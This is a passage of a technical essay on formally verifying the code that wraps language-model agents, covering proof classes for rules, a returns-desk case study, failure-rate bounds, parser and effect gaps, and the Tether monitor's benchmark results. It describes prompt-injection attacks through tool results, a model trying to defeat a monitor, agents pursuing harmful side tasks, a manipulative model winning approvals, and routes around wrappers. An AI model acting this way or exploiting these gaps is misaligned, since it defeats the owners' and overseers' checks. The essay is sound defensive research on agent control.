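The first proof lets the language model propose anything. If the rule still holds, it is "enforced". If it doesn't, a second proof assumes that the proposal satisfies a contract. The protocol derives this contract by applying the rule to the proposal as if the wrapper passed the proposal on unchanged. If the rule holds under the contract, it is "delegated" to the language model. If it doesn't, it is "broken".

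In symbols, let M be the wrapper with the proposal left free, A the assumptions about the environment, φ the formal version of the rule and C the contract. Then r is

- enforced if M satisfies (A implies φ);
- delegated if M doesn't satisfy this, but does satisfy (A and C imply φ);
- broken if M satisfies neither.

For the spending limit, the contract says that spent + n is at most 100. Three versions of the bill payer show the three classes:

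| Wrapper | Any payment | Payments that obey the contract | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the total | Holds | Holds | Enforced |
| No check | Fails at n = 101 | Holds | Delegated |
| No check, and sends each payment twice | Fails at n = 101 | Fails at n = 60 | Broken |

The last wrapper overspends even with a perfectly honest language model, since a payment of 60 becomes 120.

An enforced rule holds in every run that satisfies the assumptions about the environment. A delegated rule holds until the first turn in which a proposal violates the contract. After that, the proof no longer guarantees the rule, even if every later proposal satisfies the contract.

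Delegation resembles the `assume` statement that let the unchecked bill payer pass verification, except that the engineer knows about the assumption. The contract is written down, so the owner can check recorded runs against it, and the failed first proof produces a counterexample showing which check is missing.

### The returns desk

Shashank tested this on an assistant that handles returns for an online store. The assistant has seven tools, a "Talk to a human" button for the customer, and eleven rules, nine of which were checkable. Shashank checked ten versions of the wrapper: one with guards, a plain loop that carries out whatever action the language model outputs, and eight copies of the guarded wrapper with a one-line bug in each. Checking each version took less than a second.

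The guarded wrapper enforced eight of the nine rules. It broke the ninth because Shashank had deliberately included two rules that conflict. One requires handing the customer over as soon as they press the button, and the other requires asking whether they need anything else before ending the conversation. A solver found this conflict in 0.18 seconds, before anyone had run the assistant.

On the plain loop, all nine rules were delegated. The first attack the solver found was a $406 refund in the first turn.

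The planted bugs are the most interesting part:

| Bug in the guarded wrapper | Effect |
|---|---|
| The customer's confirmation isn't tied to the order | One rule becomes delegated |
| The refund isn't checked against the confirmed amount | One rule becomes delegated |
| The order total can come from a different order | One rule becomes delegated |
| The handover comes after three failed identity checks, not two | One rule becomes delegated |
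| The human button works only if the language model proposes nothing | One rule becomes delegated |
| An order stays eligible for return forever | One rule becomes delegated |
| Only verified customers can be handed over | One rule becomes broken |
| The loop continues after a handover | A basic condition on the loop fails |

Six of the eight bugs turn an enforced rule into a delegated one. These bugs have no visible effect as long as the language model follows the rules, so testing with a well-behaved language model won't find them. An attacker can exploit them by getting the language model to break the rules, for example by hiding instructions in a tool result. The proof finds them immediately because it covers every output the language model could produce.

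Shashank also had three language models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5) play the assistant in six scenarios each, for 18 runs and 82 turns. The guards blocked no proposals. All three models ignored a planted note saying that a refund was "pre-approved" and needed no confirmation.

The guards were useful for forcing required actions as well as blocking forbidden ones. When a customer failed the identity check twice, all three language models explained the failure but didn't propose the handover that the rules require, so the guarded wrapper forced it. The plain loop would have broken that rule even without an attacker. When Shashank replayed the solver's nine attacks on the two main wrappers, the plain loop carried out all of them, and the guarded wrapper carried out only the one for the contradictory rule.

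This is a small study, and one person wrote both the rules and the bugs. The match between each wrapper's Python code and the circuit that the solver checked was tested on 6,000 random turns but not proved. A rule's class also depends on how someone reads the rule. For example, the guarded wrapper enforces the rule on refunds over $150 if blocking the refund is enough, but only delegates it if the customer must also be handed over to a human.

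### How small failure rates add up

For a delegated rule, the owner needs to know how often the language model will break the contract. Even a low rate can be a problem, because agents take many turns. Suppose the language model breaks the contract with probability 0.1% on each turn, independently of the other turns. The chance that it gets through 500 turns without a violation is 0.999^500, or about 61%. So the chance of at least one violation is

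1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

To get this down to 1%, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.002%.

Turns in a real run are unlikely to be independent. A language model that has misread an instruction once will probably keep misreading it, which concentrates the violations in fewer runs. If each turn still has a 0.1% chance of a violation overall, the chance of at least one in 500 turns could be anything from 0.1% (every run with a violation has one on every turn) to 50% (no run has more than one). A bigger worry is that the rate may change, since an attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it every time.

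The chance of violating an enforced rule is zero, whether the system runs for 500 turns or 500 million. An enforced rule can also limit the damage when a delegated rule is broken. If the bill payer sometimes pays the wrong supplier, the spending limit still caps the total loss at 100.

### Methods that bound or estimate the rate

The obvious method is to run the language model many times and count the violations. A Clopper–Pearson interval turns the count into a range for the true rate. If there are no violations in n independent runs, the upper end of the range at 95% confidence is

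1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For the 18 runs at the returns desk, this is 18.5%. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that all runs come from the same distribution, and those runs used three language models and six hand-picked scenarios. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, we would need about 3,700 runs without a violation, and for the 0.002% in the example above, about 184,000.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show that counting violations in samples works poorly when violations are rare. With one prompt and a low-randomness setting, their samples contained no harmful answers, so the lower end of the confidence interval stayed at zero. They instead search for harmful answers by finding a direction in the language model's internal activations that is associated with harmful text and pushing the generation that way.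 When this produces a harmful answer, they calculate how likely the original, unpushed language model was to give it. The sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the rate of harmful answers, and it holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence. This bound can prove that a language model is unsafe on a prompt, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

*BEAVER* computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model gives a good answer. It builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. At any point, the lower bound is the total probability of the answers that have passed the check, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of those that have failed. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the answers still undecided. In tests on 300 prompts per task, a prompt took about two minutes.

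These bounds are impressive but far from what the owner of a long-running agent needs. The tests counted a prompt as safe if at least 90% of the probability went to good answers, but a language model that breaks a rule in 10% of its turns has an 88% chance of breaking it within 20 turns. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, while an agent's reasoning can run to thousands. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer averaged 68% and 91%, which are too far apart to measure rates near 0.1%.

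Both methods also work on one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* extends its results by drawing prompts at random from a collection of adversarial ones. For each of the five language models tested, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in an email-leak test were risky. This result is informative about randomly chosen attacks, but real attackers don't choose at random.

Wang and Wei estimate the risk for a whole run. Their method reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It learns from recorded runs how often each situation leads to each of the others, then calculates the chance that the rest of the run stays safe. This assumes that the future depends only on the chosen facts, not on how the agent got there, which is a strong assumption for a language model with a long memory. They learned each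 transition model from 30 runs, but by their own analysis a formal guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000.

| Method | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting violations | A range for the rate, with a chosen confidence | Independent runs, under the same conditions as in real use |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A certain lower bound on harm for one prompt | Access to the language model's internals; a reliable test for harm |
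| *BEAVER* | Certain bounds on both sides for one prompt | Access to token probabilities; short answers; one fixed randomness setting; a reliable test |
| Wang and Wei | An estimated chance that the run stays safe | A few facts determine the future; the recorded runs are typical |
| Havoc proof of an enforced rule | No violations | Every real effect passes through the wrapper |

Combining these would be useful, because a single theorem could then cover the enforced rules with certainty and the delegated rules with a stated probability. Moon and Varshney list this as future work.

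### Is the guarantee "independent of alignment"?

Moon and Varshney call their guarantees "independent of alignment", where alignment means training a language model to have the goals and behaviour its developers intend. They compare a verified wrapper to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure no matter what went wrong in the plant.

Rules enforced at the modelled boundary hold whatever the language model's training or goals, because the proof assumes nothing about either. Few other safety methods can offer this guarantee. Monitoring the language model's written reasoning, for instance, works only if the answer follows from that reasoning. *BEAVER* tested this on two reasoning models that drafted code before answering. When the draft passed a security check, the final answer was still certified as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

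The claim doesn't extend to the rest of the owner's list. Delegated rules depend on the language model by definition, and so do getting the invoices paid and telling the truth. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this limit, calling their method a fail-safe for a specific class of harms and recommending its use with alignment training, sandboxing and adversarial testing.

Alignment can also matter for enforced rules. The wrapper can enforce the rule "the amount spent never exceeds 100 without an approval" for any language model, but a manipulative one can write a convincing message, get the approval, and spend more than 100 without breaking the rule. Jiang and colleagues have to assume that a user who approves a value intends it for that tool, and they note that a language model acting as the approver can violate this assumption. They also warn that separately approved values can end up in a combination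 that nobody reviewed.

A misaligned language model can also do harm without breaking any rule. It could spend the whole 100 on invoices that aren't due for months, leaving nothing for the electricity bill. Every payment would go to an approved supplier and stay within the limit. To prevent this with a rule, the owner would have to anticipate it.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as language models become more capable, because it depends on ordinary code and not on learned behaviour. This is true of the theorem, but it's less clear for the assumption that every real effect passes through the wrapper, because a more capable language model is more likely to find a way around the wrapper if one exists.

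## Outputs that are not among the modelled actions

The proof for the two-step account begins with an action such as Propose(60), but a language model emits text, such as the JSON `{"action": "Propose", "amount": 60}`. A parser has to turn this text into an action before the verified wrapper receives it. Moon and Varshney call the unverified code between the model and the wrapper the "runtime type boundary".

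The text can fare in several ways:

| What happens | Example | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The parser produces the intended action | The text asks for 60, and the wrapper gets Propose(60) | Yes |
| The parser rejects the text, with no effect | The text is an apology | Yes |
| The parser silently produces a different action | The text says 1.500, which is German for 1,500, and the wrapper gets Propose(1) | Yes |
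| The program crashes | The amount is the word "sixty" | Only if the program restarts in a state that satisfies the invariant |
| The parser passes on a value outside the action type | The wrapper gets Propose(−50) | No |

The parser bug in the third row doesn't break the proof, because havoc already allows every action, whether the language model or a faulty parser picks it. The spending limit would hold even if the parser chose actions at random, though the payments would probably not be the ones the owner wanted.

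Silent conversions are common in real software. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested agents in a wrapper whose parser looks first for a line beginning "Final Answer:". If a language model writes a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the wrapper ends the run without executing the call. Depending on the language model, 0 to 42.5% of runs reported tool results when no tool had run, and Gurram attributes this largely to the parser rule.

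The EasyDeL library's parser for the language model Kimi K2 responds to any error by reporting that the reply contains no tool call and passing the text on as an ordinary message. The error handling covers the whole reply, so one unreadable call makes the parser discard the readable ones too.

Other parsers do more to repair a reply. The one in *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) fixes stray commas and quotation marks, and if the reply breaks off early, it keeps the longest part it can read. If that fails, it treats the reply as empty. Keeping part of a reply is reasonable when the replies are suggestions for a solver, but I wouldn't want it in a program that pays bills, where the missing part might have cancelled a payment in the part that was kept.

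A crash matters most in the middle of a step. In the two-step account, Confirm sends the money and then clears `pending`. If the program stops between those two lines and later restarts from its saved variables, the next Confirm sends the money again. The formal model has no state between the two lines. The permission monitor by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues uses up a permission before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so a failure can waste a permission but can't create a second one.

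### How often real outputs fail

Liu, Tan and colleagues measured how much the form of a tool matters.

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) rewrote one set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and ran eleven language models on the same 2,748 tasks with each version. One version merged all the tools for a subject into a single tool that takes the operation's name as an argument. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept calling the old tool names, and the environment rejected 66% of its calls. With a different layout for the merged tool, Qwen3.5-9B produced malformed calls on 24.8% of requests.

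More capable language models also make such errors. The programmer Armin Ronacher inspected failed file-edit calls by Claude Opus 4.8. In these calls, the old and new text were correct to the byte, but the model had added nonsense fields at the end. This happened about 20% of the time in one user's long session but never with a fresh one-line request, so a short test would have missed it.

Some runs produce no usable output. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written procedures, 7.6% of runs with the language model GPT-OSS crashed, including 23.4% of those in one subject area.

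The error rate also depends on who runs the language model. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the developer of Kimi K2 ran thousands of tool calls on its own service with no schema errors, but matching this on the serving engine vLLM required debugging. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, found that tool-call accuracy for the same language model varies more between providers than standard benchmarks suggest. An owner who changes provider may therefore also be changing the parser.

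All these figures count errors that a check caught. They don't measure how often a value outside the type gets past the parser, which is the case that matters for the proof.

### A payment of −50

The theorem about the two-step account is that if every action belongs to the action type, then every step is safe. The type contains Propose(n) only for natural numbers n. Once Propose(−50) gets in, the condition is false, and the theorem does not cover that step or any later one. The theorem is still true, because an if-then statement with a false condition is true, and Dafny would verify the same file again.

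As with a delegated rule after a broken contract, later valid actions don't restore the guarantee, because the bad value may have left the account in a state that no valid run can reach.

An honest language model could easily propose −50, for example after reading a credit note from a supplier. Python's whole numbers include negative ones, so a Python parser may well let it through. Suppose the bank ignores requests to transfer a negative amount, and the wrapper doesn't check the bank's reply:

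| Action | Wrapper's check | spent | pending | Money that has left the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose(−50) | 0 − 50 ≤ 100 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Confirm | none | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose(150) | −50 + 150 ≤ 100 | −50 | 150 | 0 |
| Confirm | none | 100 | 0 | 150 |

The wrapper's records end up looking normal, with 100 spent and nothing pending, but 150 has left the account. Starting with −1,000,000 works just as well, so the account effectively has no limit.

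The invariant from the proof (spent + pending ≤ 100 and paid = spent) still holds in every row. The formal model adds −50 to `paid` as if money had come back, so `paid` always equals `spent` and also ends at 100. The only failure is that `paid` no longer matches the money actually sent.

Declaring n as an integer and repeating the proof wouldn't reveal the problem, because the proof succeeds for all integers once "spent ≤ 100" is added to the invariant. The engineer also has to describe what the bank does with a negative amount. If Confirm adds to `paid` only when `pending` is positive, the proof fails, because confirming −50 leaves `spent` at −50 and `paid` at 0.

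The fix is to accept a proposal only if 0 ≤ n and spent + n ≤ 100. We can then add "pending ≥ 0" to the invariant, and the original argument works for every integer.

Besides negative numbers, Python's standard JSON reader accepts NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Comparing NaN with anything using ≤ or > gives false. For natural numbers, "accept if spent + n ≤ 100" and "refuse if spent + n > 100" are the same rule, but if n is NaN, the first version refuses the proposal and the second accepts it. After a Confirm, `spent` is also NaN, so the second version accepts every later amount.

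### The right type with another meaning

A value can belong to the declared type and still mean something the engineer didn't intend. The PocketFlow proof has a possible example. The published theorem states that every recorded read path satisfies `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`, which compares two strings. Suppose the workspace is `/work/agent`:

| Path | Starts with the root? | File that the system opens |
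|---|---|---|
| `/work/agent/notes.txt` | Yes | A file in the workspace |
| `/work/agent/../../etc/passwd` | Yes | `/etc/passwd`, because each `..` goes up one directory |
| `/work/agent-keys/bank.txt` | Yes | A file in a neighbouring directory |
| `/work/agent/link` | Yes | Whatever file the link points to |

The string test shows that the file is in the workspace only if the program first normalises the path, by resolving "." and ".." and following any symbolic links, and then compares whole directory names. The links must also stay the same between the check and the read. Metere lists changes of this kind among the things a containment proof doesn't cover.

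This analysis concerns the published excerpt, which gives the theorem but not the code that prepares the paths. Moon and Varshney keep the full source separately, which may normalise the paths. If it does, the guarantee about files depends on the normalising code as well as the theorem.

Wrong values seem to be a bigger problem in practice than wrong types. *Agent Seer* (2026) sorted records with faulty tool arguments by their main fault, which was an inaccurate value in 223 records, the format in 35 and the type in 31. One cause, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, is that language models tend to invent a plausible value when a request leaves out a required one, instead of asking for it.

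Later steps often don't correct such a mistake. Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among runs where the altered call executed without errors, it rose by 44.7 percentage points.

One remedy is to specify where a value must come from. The policy language by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues can require a recipient's address to match a particular field from a particular directory lookup. If a later lookup returns a different address, the monitor blocks that recipient for the rest of the task. The directory must still be correct, because the monitor would enforce a wrong address just as strictly.

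### Tools added after the proof

The action type in a proof is fixed, but a running agent's tools may change. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. The protocol lets a server announce its tools while the agent is running, so a bill payer verified with two actions could later gain a third, such as `IssueRefund`.

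If the wrapper handles a fixed list of cases, it has no code for `IssueRefund` and can only refuse or crash. But if it looks up each tool by name in a registry and runs whatever it finds, it issues the refund without applying the spending check. The real action space is then larger than the modelled one, so the theorem doesn't cover the refund, just as it didn't cover −50.

PocketFlow's theorem treats the list of approved tools as a constant that can have any value, so the operator can choose a longer list without redoing the proof. The agent will still call only approved tools, but the theorem doesn't restrict what a newly approved tool does.

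A tool can also change while keeping its name. In a worked example by Metere, a skill that summarises web pages declares two capabilities, network access and file reading, but its script also writes to a cache. Metere's analysis of the script catches the undeclared write before the skill loads.

### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to havoc the raw text and verify the parser together with the wrapper. For a rule like the spending limit, the engineer only has to prove that the parser always finishes, never crashes, and always returns a member of the action type. The proof holds even if the parser misreads 60 as 16.

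Proving that a parser reads its input correctly is harder. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of automatic solvers. Two of the checkers' parsers have proofs against specifications that reviewers had read. A third was only compared with another parser, and a fourth was only reviewed and tested with planted bugs. Even with a verified parser, the checker for one file format relies on 434 lines of trusted input and output code.

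If a provider hosts the language model, the provider's server has often parsed the model's text before the wrapper receives anything. The engineer can then havoc whatever arrives over the network, which removes the provider's parser from the trusted base for enforced rules.

A second remedy is to refuse everything the wrapper doesn't recognise. Metere's sorting of tool calls into declared capabilities and refusals works this way. It is a typed dispatch gate, a function π that receives every output y of the language model. If D is the set of declared capabilities and cap(y) is the capability that y needs, then

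π(y) = cap(y) if cap(y) is in D, and π(y) = ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ means refusal. The gate has an answer for every output, so a misspelt tool name or a tool added after the proof leads to a refusal. In Metere's software the gate raises an error, which the surrounding code has to catch and treat as a step with no effect.

This gate wouldn't stop the negative payment, because Propose(−50) requires the same capability as Propose(50). The arguments need their own checks. The monitor by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues can restrict a number to a range and rejects calls with undeclared argument names.

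Refusing unmodelled outputs loses some useful work. Liu and colleagues compared rejecting badly formed calls with executing the action that was evidently intended. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with fully merged tools, executing the intended action raised the success rate by 69 percentage points. For the newest language models in the test, the gain was at most 2 points. Sometimes rejecting a call and letting the language model try again worked better than guessing, by 13 points in one case. Refusing by default therefore seems to lose little useful work with recent language models.

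Run-time type checks are a third remedy, but they must be at least as strict as the type in the proof, and the usual ones are not. The checker in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tests that the function exists, that the argument names match and that each value has the declared data type, such as integer. The value −50 passes because it is an integer. JSON Schema, the usual language for describing tool arguments, can express a minimum of 0, but the engineer has to add it.

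The parser should also reject extra fields. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of small language models, reports two scores for this reason, one that tolerates extra arguments and one that doesn't. If the extra field in a payment is `"currency": "USD"`, ignoring it changes the amount. Rejecting extra fields also blocks some correct actions, such as the edits that Ronacher saw fail, which a lenient parser would have executed.

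Some providers offer a strict mode that forces tool calls to match their schema, and turning it on eliminated the failures in Ronacher's runs. Strict mode reduces refusals, but the wrapper still needs its own check unless the owner trusts the provider's.

At this boundary, a run-time check seems worth keeping even when a type is supposed to guarantee the same condition. The test 0 ≤ n looks pointless to anyone who sees that n is a natural number, but it may be the only thing that stops −50. Metere advises against having both the type and the check, because a future maintainer may delete the check as redundant. A comment explaining why the check is there would be a better solution.

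The last remedy is to redo the proof whenever the tools change. If the wrapper handles each action in a `match` statement, Dafny rejects the program until somebody adds a case for the new action. For a small system, most of the effort goes into deciding what the new tool may do and writing that down.

Metere automates part of this by repeating the checks each time a skill loads. If the results differ from the signed ones, the runtime lowers the skill's verification level. The slowest check takes a few seconds when the skill is first verified. Metere's theorem assumes a full program analysis, but the default software looks for risky operations with text patterns, which can miss effects that the full analysis would find.

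An agent may discover tools during a run, when there is no time for a new proof. The wrapper therefore has to refuse each new tool until somebody has added it to the action type and verified the result, which gives up much of the convenience of run-time discovery.

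## Actions with effects the formal model leaves out

Suppose the bill payer's bank charges a fee of 3 for every transfer. The language model proposes payments of 60 and then 40, the parser reads both correctly, and the wrapper approves both because they add up to exactly the spending limit of 100. The account loses 106. Both actions belong to the action type, and the proof of the spending limit covers every step of the run, but the event `Paid(60)` in the formal model leaves out the fee that comes with a real payment of 60.

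A payment library could cause a bigger error by resending any request that the bank is slow to answer. If the bank has already carried out the first request, a payment of 60 becomes 120, but the wrapper records only 60.

Both problems are easy to fix once somebody notices them, but Dafny can't detect them because the formal model contains only what the engineer wrote down. So Moon and Varshney have to assume effect exclusivity, meaning that the boundary events capture every real effect. In these two examples, the effect passes through the wrapper but the event records the wrong amount. Other effects bypass the wrapper.

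### How effect exclusivity fails

**Direct calls.** A Python program can normally open any file that its user account can open, and contact any server that the network lets it reach. Every library in the program can do the same without going through the verified loop. For example, the library that reads PDF invoices might contact its maker's server to check for updates. No action of the language model triggered this, and no event records it. To check effect exclusivity, an engineer therefore has to examine the whole program, including the parts unrelated to payments.

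Two payments checked at the same time can both pass, as happened with the C wrapper. The same thing can happen during a software update if the old and new copies of the program briefly run side by side and each keeps its own total.

The formal model puts events in order but has no clock, so it leaves out effects that depend on timing. Suppose the limit is 100 per day, and the wrapper resets `spent` at midnight. If the bank is in another time zone, its statement can show 200 for a single day. A program's response time can also reveal information, because it may depend on a secret even when the answer doesn't.

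Faults in the hardware or the operating system can break any program, verified or not. Suppose the account has spent 96, which the computer stores in binary as 1100000. If a fault flips the first digit, the stored number becomes 0100000, which is 32. The wrapper will then approve another 68, for a total of 164. Moon and Varshney give an operating system example, a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give a program extra privileges and that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

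Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified wrapper inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can do. If the sandbox allows connections only to the bank and the language model's provider, it blocks the PDF library's update check, even if nobody knew the library made one. The sandbox can't block forbidden payments while allowing permitted ones, since both go to the bank, so the owner still needs the wrapper. The sandbox must also work correctly, and experts have usually audited such software but not proved it correct.

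Other formal guardrails for agents depend on the same assumption. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check each proposed action before the agent can carry it out. The paper assumes a superhuman adversary who knows all the rules and how the checker works, but who cannot alter the checker or act on the world without going through it. It also excludes physical tampering and side channels. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests, and the core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. I find it hard to assume both superhuman ability and no way around the checker, because we'd expect a superhuman adversary to find a route that the designers had missed.

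### Running a shell command before deciding on it

A shell command almost always has effects that its formal description leaves out, as in the earlier example of `python pay.py`. Narrow tools avoid this problem, but a coding agent has to run programs it has just written.

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities presented another approach in *Tether*. Their system lets the command run, watches what it does, and only then decides whether the effects may become real:

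1. The system runs the command in isolation, with a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the temporary layer. A proxy holds back its network requests.
2. The system records the command's system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. From these it infers a list of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, write, copy and upload.
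3. A monitor written in Lean checks the abstract actions against a policy.
4. If the policy allows all of them, the system applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the temporary layer away.

Network requests need a decision sooner, because many programs can't continue without an answer. The proxy therefore forwards or drops each request based on what the command has done so far. A request can't be taken back once it has gone out, so the system can try file changes and discard them, but it would have to judge a payment before it goes out.

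The inference deliberately over-approximates what a script does. If a script reads file A and later writes to file B, the system treats this as copying A into B, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This can cause false alarms, but missing an action could let a forbidden effect through.

The monitor also has a memory. It keeps a confidentiality label for every file (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order) and one for the agent's working memory. When data from several sources are combined, the result gets the highest of their labels. In the paper's main example, an agent may upload a status report to a website, but the company's inventory must stay private:

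| Command | Inferred action | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, website) | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report | upload(report, website) | Sensitive | Denied |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that checks one command at a time must give the same result for both.

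Some other monitors search a log of past events instead of keeping labels. They then need a separate pattern for every possible chain of copies. With m ways of copying a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + m^k

patterns. For three ways of copying and chains of up to five, this is 363 patterns, none of which matches a chain of six. With labels, a single rule covers chains of any length.

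### Seven invariants and an unproved condition

The researchers wrote a policy of 24 rules for their experiments and proved seven invariants about it in Lean. Slightly simplified, they are:

- If the agent starts without Secret data, it never sees any.
- Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't gain extra privileges.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
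- Once it has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't change protected files at all, except for caches.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only the local network and the application's own services.
- No data reaches a host on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent communicates only with those, the local network and the application's services.

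The theorem covers traces of any length. The core of the first invariant shows how such a proof goes. Let T be the confidentiality label of the agent's working memory. Only two of the 11 abstract actions change T: reading a file, and receiving data from the network. Both set

T′ = the higher of T and the label of the source.

The policy denies both actions when the source is Secret. If T is at most Sensitive and the policy allows the action, T′ is the higher of two labels that are each at most Sensitive, so T′ is at most Sensitive too. The other nine actions don't change T. By induction, T never becomes Secret. The full invariant covers the data as well as the label, so the proof also has to show that a label follows its data from file to file.

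As in a havoc proof, the language model may output any commands. But the theorem is about abstract actions, so it covers a command's real effects only if the inference captures them. If the inference missed an upload, the trace in the Lean proof would omit it, and all seven invariants would hold for that trace even though data had been sent out. *Tether* calls the required match between system calls and abstract actions the "semantic contract", and nobody has proved that the system fulfils it.

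The researchers tested the match by fuzzing, which means running a program on randomly generated inputs. Their fuzzer generates a series of file operations whose correct abstract actions are known. For each operation, it randomly picks one of the many ways to perform it on Linux. It then runs the resulting script in isolation and compares the monitor's decision and final labels with the correct ones. This is much better than trying a few commands by hand, but it covers only the ways of moving data that somebody thought to build into the fuzzer.

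The trusted base is large. It contains the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file layer, the proxy and the inference, along with Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. In return, the owner gets a more believable form of effect exclusivity. A program the agent has just written won't necessarily send its effects through a wrapper's typed actions, but it needs the operating system to open a file or contact a server.

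The researchers list several kinds of activity that their prototype can't observe. Some operating system interfaces transfer data without the calls that the tracer monitors, so the system has to block those interfaces. Tracing stops when the main command ends, so it misses what background processes do later. The prototype can read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to the simulated servers in its tests.

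### What the 100% covers

The researchers tested the system on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering on simulated production systems). In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its main task. They compared the system with two versions of Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. One version used the default rules, and the other also received the text of the 24-rule policy.

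| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, out of 344 | False alarms, out of 1,590 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 100% depends on how the researchers selected the runs. They first removed runs that they couldn't replay. Of the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, could be captured by the tracer, and had effects the system already modelled. Blocking every harmful run in this set is a real achievement, since the language model missed around a tenth of them. But the 100% doesn't estimate how many attacks the system would stop in practice.

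The selection also favours the system in the comparison. A language model may detect malicious code by reading it, but the system can't, because writing harmful code to a permitted file uses the same system calls as writing good code. According to the researchers, 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena need this sort of judgement about content, and none of them are among the 344.

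Another 36.3% of runs on the first benchmark and 71.5% on the second involve background processes or databases. The system can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't yet tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. It's unclear from the paper whether the percentages refer to all replayable runs or only to those outside the selected set. If they refer to all replayable runs, the selected runs make up at most about 36% of the first benchmark and 6% of the second.

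There are two more reasons for caution. The researchers refined the 24 rules over several rounds by trying them on benchmark runs, so the final test wasn't on fresh data, though they did set up each task's permissions without looking at the harmful side tasks. The agents in the recordings also weren't trying to get past this particular monitor.

In a separate experiment, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash knew about the monitor and tried to defeat it on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system, as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. But here too, a second language model discarded every action that the system didn't model.

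The researchers consider the refusal correct in 57 of the 74 false alarms. In 50 of these, the agent edited a protected file although the task hadn't asked for it, and in 7 it contacted a host that the task hadn't listed. The other 17 false alarms came from commands that open secret files incidentally, such as a search through the whole disk. Counting only those 17, the false alarm rate is 1.1%.

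Even so, most alarms in real use would be false, because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 runs, a system with these rates would stop all 100 harmful ones and about 4,650 harmless ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

### Events that nobody recorded

A monitor can also fail because the record lacks information its rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks. A typical rule requires approval before an irreversible action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read text that may contain hidden instructions, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the benign runs.

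The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that requires approval for a type of action flags every action of that type. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of benign runs. Someone who uses an agent to pay bills would soon turn off a monitor with that many false alarms.

More detailed records would help, as long as the attacker can't write to them. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a rule about where a payee's details came from. One planted line of text defeated the simple version of the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it fixed this without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

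### What failed in earlier verified systems

The 2017 study of verified distributed systems by Fonseca and colleagues is the best evidence on how such gaps matter in practice. Of its 16 bugs, 11 were in the shims, and sorting those by cause shows which beliefs about the outside world turned out to be false:

| Cause | Bugs | Example of a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | The network delivers every message exactly once |
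| Disk operations | 3 | A write to disk happens completely or not at all |
| Resource limits | 3 | A message can be as long as necessary |

Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang, which is embarrassing for systems whose purpose is to keep a service running.

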